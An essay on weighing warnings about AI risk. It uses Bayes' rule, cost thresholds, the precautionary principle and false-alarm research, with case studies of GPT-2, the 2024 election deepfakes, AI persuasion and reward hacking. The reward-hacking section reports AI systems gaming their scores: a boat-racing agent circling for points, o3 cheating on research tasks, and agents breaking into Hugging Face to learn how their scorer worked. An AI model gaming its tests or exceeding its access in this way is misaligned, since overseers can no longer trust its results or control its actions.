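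The frame of a warning usually suggests a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. A warning that AI agents could disable hospitals might suggest nuclear accidents, but a listener could also compare it with computer worms, new medical equipment or earlier warnings about AI. Each class gives a different prior, or starting probability that the danger is real. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases can't be used to estimate a prior, because they came from lists of complaints.

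Anyone weighing a new warning can easily count the same evidence twice. If the prior is the share of new technologies that turned out to be dangerous, the warning is further evidence. If the prior is instead the share of past warnings that proved correct, it already accounts for the fact that somebody gave a warning, so the estimate should change only because of what distinguishes this warning from the others, such as better data or a more disinterested speaker.

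### Would people have warned anyway?

A warning is strong evidence if people would probably give it when the danger was real and probably wouldn't when it was not. Bayes' rule expresses this with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning | real) / P(warning | unreal)

The prior odds are the odds that the danger is real before the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. P(warning | real) is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, and P(warning | unreal) is its probability if the danger is not.

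Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of new technologies carry a certain kind of danger, and that 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones attract warnings. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 are dangerous and 40 of those attract warnings. Of the 950 harmless ones, 190 attract warnings. A technology with a warning therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of being dangerous, or about 17 per cent.

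If harmless technologies attract warnings 60 per cent of the time, there are 570 false warnings instead of 190, and the probability falls to about 7 per cent. The table also shows the results for two other priors.

| Prior | Harmless technologies attract warnings 20% of the time | Harmless technologies attract warnings 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 3% |
| 5% | 17% | 7% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |

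The speaker's motives matter because they affect how likely the warning would be if there were no danger. If a company would describe its product as dangerously powerful whether or not it was, its warning should barely change our estimate of the danger. Any test results the company publishes still deserve attention, especially if outsiders can repeat the tests.

A warning that costs the speaker money can be strong evidence even if few people would give it. Suppose only 10 per cent of employees who knew of a real danger would resign in warning, while 1 per cent would do so over an imaginary one. Such a resignation is ten times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the probability of danger from 5 per cent, say, to 34 per cent. But an employee who is honestly mistaken may be just as willing to resign.

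### What acting costs, and what waiting costs

Whether 17 per cent is high enough to justify acting depends on what the action would cost and achieve. Call the probability that the danger is real *p*, the loss it would cause *L*, the share of that loss that acting would prevent *e*, and the cost of acting *C*. Acting prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

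Suppose that in the invented example *C* is 5 and *L* is 100, in the same units, and *e* is 0.5. The threshold is then 5/50, or 10 per cent. The 17 per cent probability is above it and the 7 per cent probability is below it, so the decision depends on how readily people warn about harmless things.

Legislators can usually choose something between drastic action and no action. If the possible loss is 100, a measure that costs 1 and prevents a fifth of that loss is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 5 per cent, so it would be worth taking even at 7 per cent. Reporting rules and independent tests are often measures of this kind.

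The prior may be only a rough guess, but that is sometimes enough. With warning rates of 80 and 20 per cent, the probability after a warning passes the 10 per cent threshold whenever the prior is above about 2.7 per cent. Someone who puts the prior at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent can therefore agree to act without settling their disagreement. If plausible priors fall on both sides of 2.7 per cent, more research on the prior is worth funding.

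The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can also wait and learn more. Suppose a year of free research would show for certain whether the danger was real, and acting a year later would work just as well unless the harm had become irreversible by then. If the danger had a 17 per cent chance of being real, waiting would probably avoid an unnecessary measure. Waiting would be the better choice unless a real danger had more than about a 53 per cent chance of becoming irreversible during the year.

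If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, that limit falls to about 5 per cent. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when a loss is very large and likely to become permanent soon. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recoverable disasters, however terrible, from extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human control. A speaker who puts a danger in the second group needs to explain why people could not recover from it.

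Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help in weighing a warning, because any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice. The same reasoning could support a ban on AI because it might kill everyone, or faster development because AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise do so.

Some sceptics accept that the loss could be enormous but think that acting early would prevent little of it, which makes *e* small in the formula. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares designing safeguards for superintelligence now to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI systems that need them. Their survey is not neutral, because they set out to rebut the sceptics, but they are right that waiting can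 also reduce *e*, as Collingridge's dilemma implies.

### Does the precautionary principle help?

The precautionary principle is an older answer to the same problem. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Union's treaty bases EU environmental policy on the principle, and France added it to its constitution in 2005.

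In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee argues that officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence than scientists need to establish a cause. He gives three examples in which four to seven cases of rare cancers or reduced sperm counts were enough to justify prompt regulation. The threshold formula supports his argument. If a measure is cheap and the possible loss is large, a 10 per cent chance of harm may justify the measure, even though that probability is too low to establish a cause scientifically.

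The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. He argues that if the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids every option, because regulation carries risks as well. A government that applied it to an AI model for drug research would have to forbid releasing the model, since criminals might misuse it, and also forbid withholding it, since patients might die without the drugs it could help develop.

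This is a serious problem for a rule that considers only the risks of the new technology. It is less serious for the Rio version, which calls for cost-effective measures and so requires some comparison of costs. Gee's definition also includes the pros and cons of both action and inaction. He attributes much of the opposition to companies protecting their profits and to scientists who demand too much proof. That may explain why some people object, but it has no bearing on whether Sunstein's argument is sound.

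In its moderate form, the principle mainly corrects the habit of treating an unproven risk as if it didn't exist. It doesn't determine how much to spend or which of two risky options to choose. Someone who invokes it still has to estimate a measure's costs, the possible loss, and the share of that loss the measure would prevent.

### GPT-2 and the dangerous text generator

Three earlier warnings about AI show how the procedure works when some of the outcomes are known. A warning that hasn't come true may have been wrong about the mechanism, or it may have been early because the mechanism needs better technology or wider use. People may also have averted the harm, in which case the harm should have appeared where nobody took precautions.

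In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

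OpenAI's claim, without its framing, was that releasing GPT-2 would noticeably increase online deception. The proposed mechanism was that the model would make false text cheaper to produce and that the extra text would deceive more people. OpenAI had something to gain from the warning, since withholding a model attracted far more publicity than another technical paper would have. A listener in 2019 should therefore have put a fairly high probability on OpenAI issuing the warning even if the danger wasn't real.

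But the precaution also did little harm. It delayed access to one model by less than a year, though it made OpenAI's claims harder for outsiders to check. It may not have prevented much either, because two graduate students published their own copy of the model that August. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delay did 0.5 units of harm and, if the danger was real, would have prevented a tenth of a 100-unit loss. The delay was then worthwhile if the chance that the danger was real was more than 5 per cent.

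The warning was almost certainly wrong about GPT-2 itself. The staged release can't explain the lack of harm, because anyone could download the full model after November 2019 and still no wave of deception followed. But the warning was early about language models in general. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result.

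### The election fakes of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts and leaders ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated fakes, as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Countries with billions of people in total would hold elections that year. Also in January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary.

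The warnings combined the claim that people would make AI fakes to influence elections with the claim that the fakes would mislead enough voters to change results. The first proved correct, but little evidence has emerged for the second. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In the other half, they thought people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI.

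Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and its fact-checkers could not see private messages. Nobody can rule out that a fake affected a close local race. Still, if AI fakes had decided elections in several countries, researchers would probably have found at least one clear case by now.

Regulators and companies may have averted some of the harm. American regulators declared AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal within weeks of the New Hampshire calls. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the presidential election. But many of those requests may have been jokes, and people who wanted to deceive voters could use other tools without such restrictions. Researchers could estimate how much the safeguards helped by comparing elections in countries with strong and weak protections, allowing for differences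 in how much people there already relied on rumour.

The prediction that fakes would decide elections in 2024 looks mostly wrong. A crudely edited video or a real photograph with a false caption was already enough for people who wanted to believe it. Many people had assumed instead that a shortage of convincing fakes limited political deception.

### Can AI change people's minds?

The broader fear, that AI could manipulate the public, now has better support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted in June 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged typed messages with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who could choose their issues, prepare in advance and win bonuses of £1,000.

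The AI systems changed people's attitudes by 6 percentage points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against them, the AI systems still led by about 4 points. They lost that lead only when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as a person. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants largely couldn't tell them apart.

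In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, while talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. This is evidence that the AI changed what people did as well as what they said in a survey.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Most voters wouldn't spend that long debating a chatbot run by someone they don't know, although many already talk to chatbots they chose themselves.

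These results support part of the 2019 warning, because they show that AI-written text can change minds, though GPT-2 could not have held such a conversation. They are less relevant to the 2024 warning, which concerned fake images and voices rather than arguments. The "deepfake" frame led officials to favour labels and detection tools, but a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate isn't faking anything. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They suggest paying more attention to who controls the systems, since a company could decide which positions its model will argue for.

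### Pursuing the score instead of the task

The third warning came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers. Among other problems, it described reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earned points for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

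This claim needed little restating, because the paper framed the danger as an engineering fault and described a mechanism that others could test. The claim would have been weakened if capable systems had kept doing the intended task when cheating would have earned more reward. The researchers stood to gain some attention and funding, but they were mainly asking for experiments, and a listener could think those worth funding without being very confident in the warning.

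Evidence came within months, in December 2016, when OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets, so instead of finishing the race, the program drove the boat in circles and hit the same three targets repeatedly. The boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

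Later systems did the same in more serious work. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where the scoring method was often visible to it. On a broader set of tasks it cheated in under 1 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on the test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were mostly trying to learn how their scorer worked.

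The 2016 warning was right about the mechanism but early about the scale. Researchers have had ten years to work on the problem and have not averted it. That gives Littman's airbag argument some support, since naming the fault in advance did not fix it. But the warning helped later investigators know what to look for, and they might otherwise have taken longer to recognise cheating in more complicated systems.

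Reward hacking alone doesn't show that extinction will follow. The later steps, in which the effects spread and nobody can stop them, still need their own evidence. Three famous warnings also cannot show how often warnings about AI come true.

### Do AI safety advocates cry wolf?

In late 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a problem with crying wolf. Companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended, so people were starting to discount the predictions.

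The charge would be fair if advocates had predicted that those systems would cause a catastrophe. The best-known appeals, the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause and the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, did not predict this or give a date for disaster. Asking for a safety rule is also different from predicting what will happen without one, just as a town can require smoke alarms without expecting every house to burn.

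Advocates have given critics some reasons to doubt their warnings. Some proposals in 2023 would have imposed strict controls on models no more powerful than those already available to the public. When those models did no great harm, the proposals looked like false alarms. A warning with no date or probability also can't be proved wrong, which protects the speaker's record but leaves everyone else no way to judge the warning.

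People who issue warnings can be judged fairly if they state probabilities. If someone issues ten unrelated warnings and gives each a 10 per cent chance of coming true, there is a 35 per cent chance that none will (0.9¹⁰), even if the estimates are right. Ten misses would therefore be weak evidence against that person. If they had given each warning a 90 per cent chance, ten misses would show that their estimates were far too high.

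A good warning system can also produce mostly false alarms. In the invented example, acting on the warnings was worthwhile even though 190 of the 230 were false. That share, 83 per cent, is the false alarm ratio. It differs from P(warning | unreal), the share of unreal risks that drew a warning, which was only 20 per cent. Confusing the two makes a useful source look useless. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, report that about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. People still have good reason to take shelter, because sheltering takes little effort and a tornado could kill them.

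### What false alarms do to trust

Weather agencies have long worried that people will stop listening to warnings after too many false alarms. The evidence is mixed, partly because people misjudge how often their local warnings are wrong. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed Americans within a month of a tornado warning. Almost 65 per cent estimated that one or two in ten local warnings were false alarms, although in most areas more than half were. Even so, people in counties with higher actual false alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter or other precautions.

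Lim and colleagues found no such link in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. By contrast, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* found that, among 997 residents in Japan, those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The actual false alarm ratio made no clear difference to what they believed.

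These are surveys, and places with many false alarms differ in other ways too. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, used records of deaths and injuries instead. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, even after allowing for storm strength and warning length. However, these records can't show whether people had ignored the warnings.

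Experiments that isolate the effect of false alarms suggest that it is real but modest. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes one in which participants received advice on whether to salt icy roads. They trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 68 per cent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64 per cent were.

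*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an experiment in which people in Britain saw a series of forecasts and could pay for protection against extreme weather. Participants who had seen many false alarms paid less after a warning, but the probability in the forecast had a much larger effect, and people still paid more when it was higher. Missed alarms made people spend more on protection whether or not they received a warning.

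A single false alarm may do little damage, but repeated ones can do more. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most remained willing to follow such alerts. Nautilus reports that in Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure kept going off by accident. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew that waiting was probably the wrong decision.

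A tornado warning is proved right or wrong within the hour, but a warning about AI may take decades to test. Weather warnings in a country also usually come from one official agency with a published record, whereas AI warnings come from researchers, companies, campaigners and anonymous accounts, so a careful speaker can lose credibility when someone else exaggerates. The weather studies are therefore only a rough guide to AI warnings, but they give little support to the idea that a few false alarms will make the public ignore later ones.

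Research on false alarms suggests some ways to limit the damage they cause. A speaker can state a probability, which people seem able to use even when earlier forecasts have been wrong. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their warnings, because this can reduce scepticism. For AI, that could mean setting a date to review each warning, then publishing what happened and whether the speaker now thinks the warning was wrong or early, or the harm was averted.
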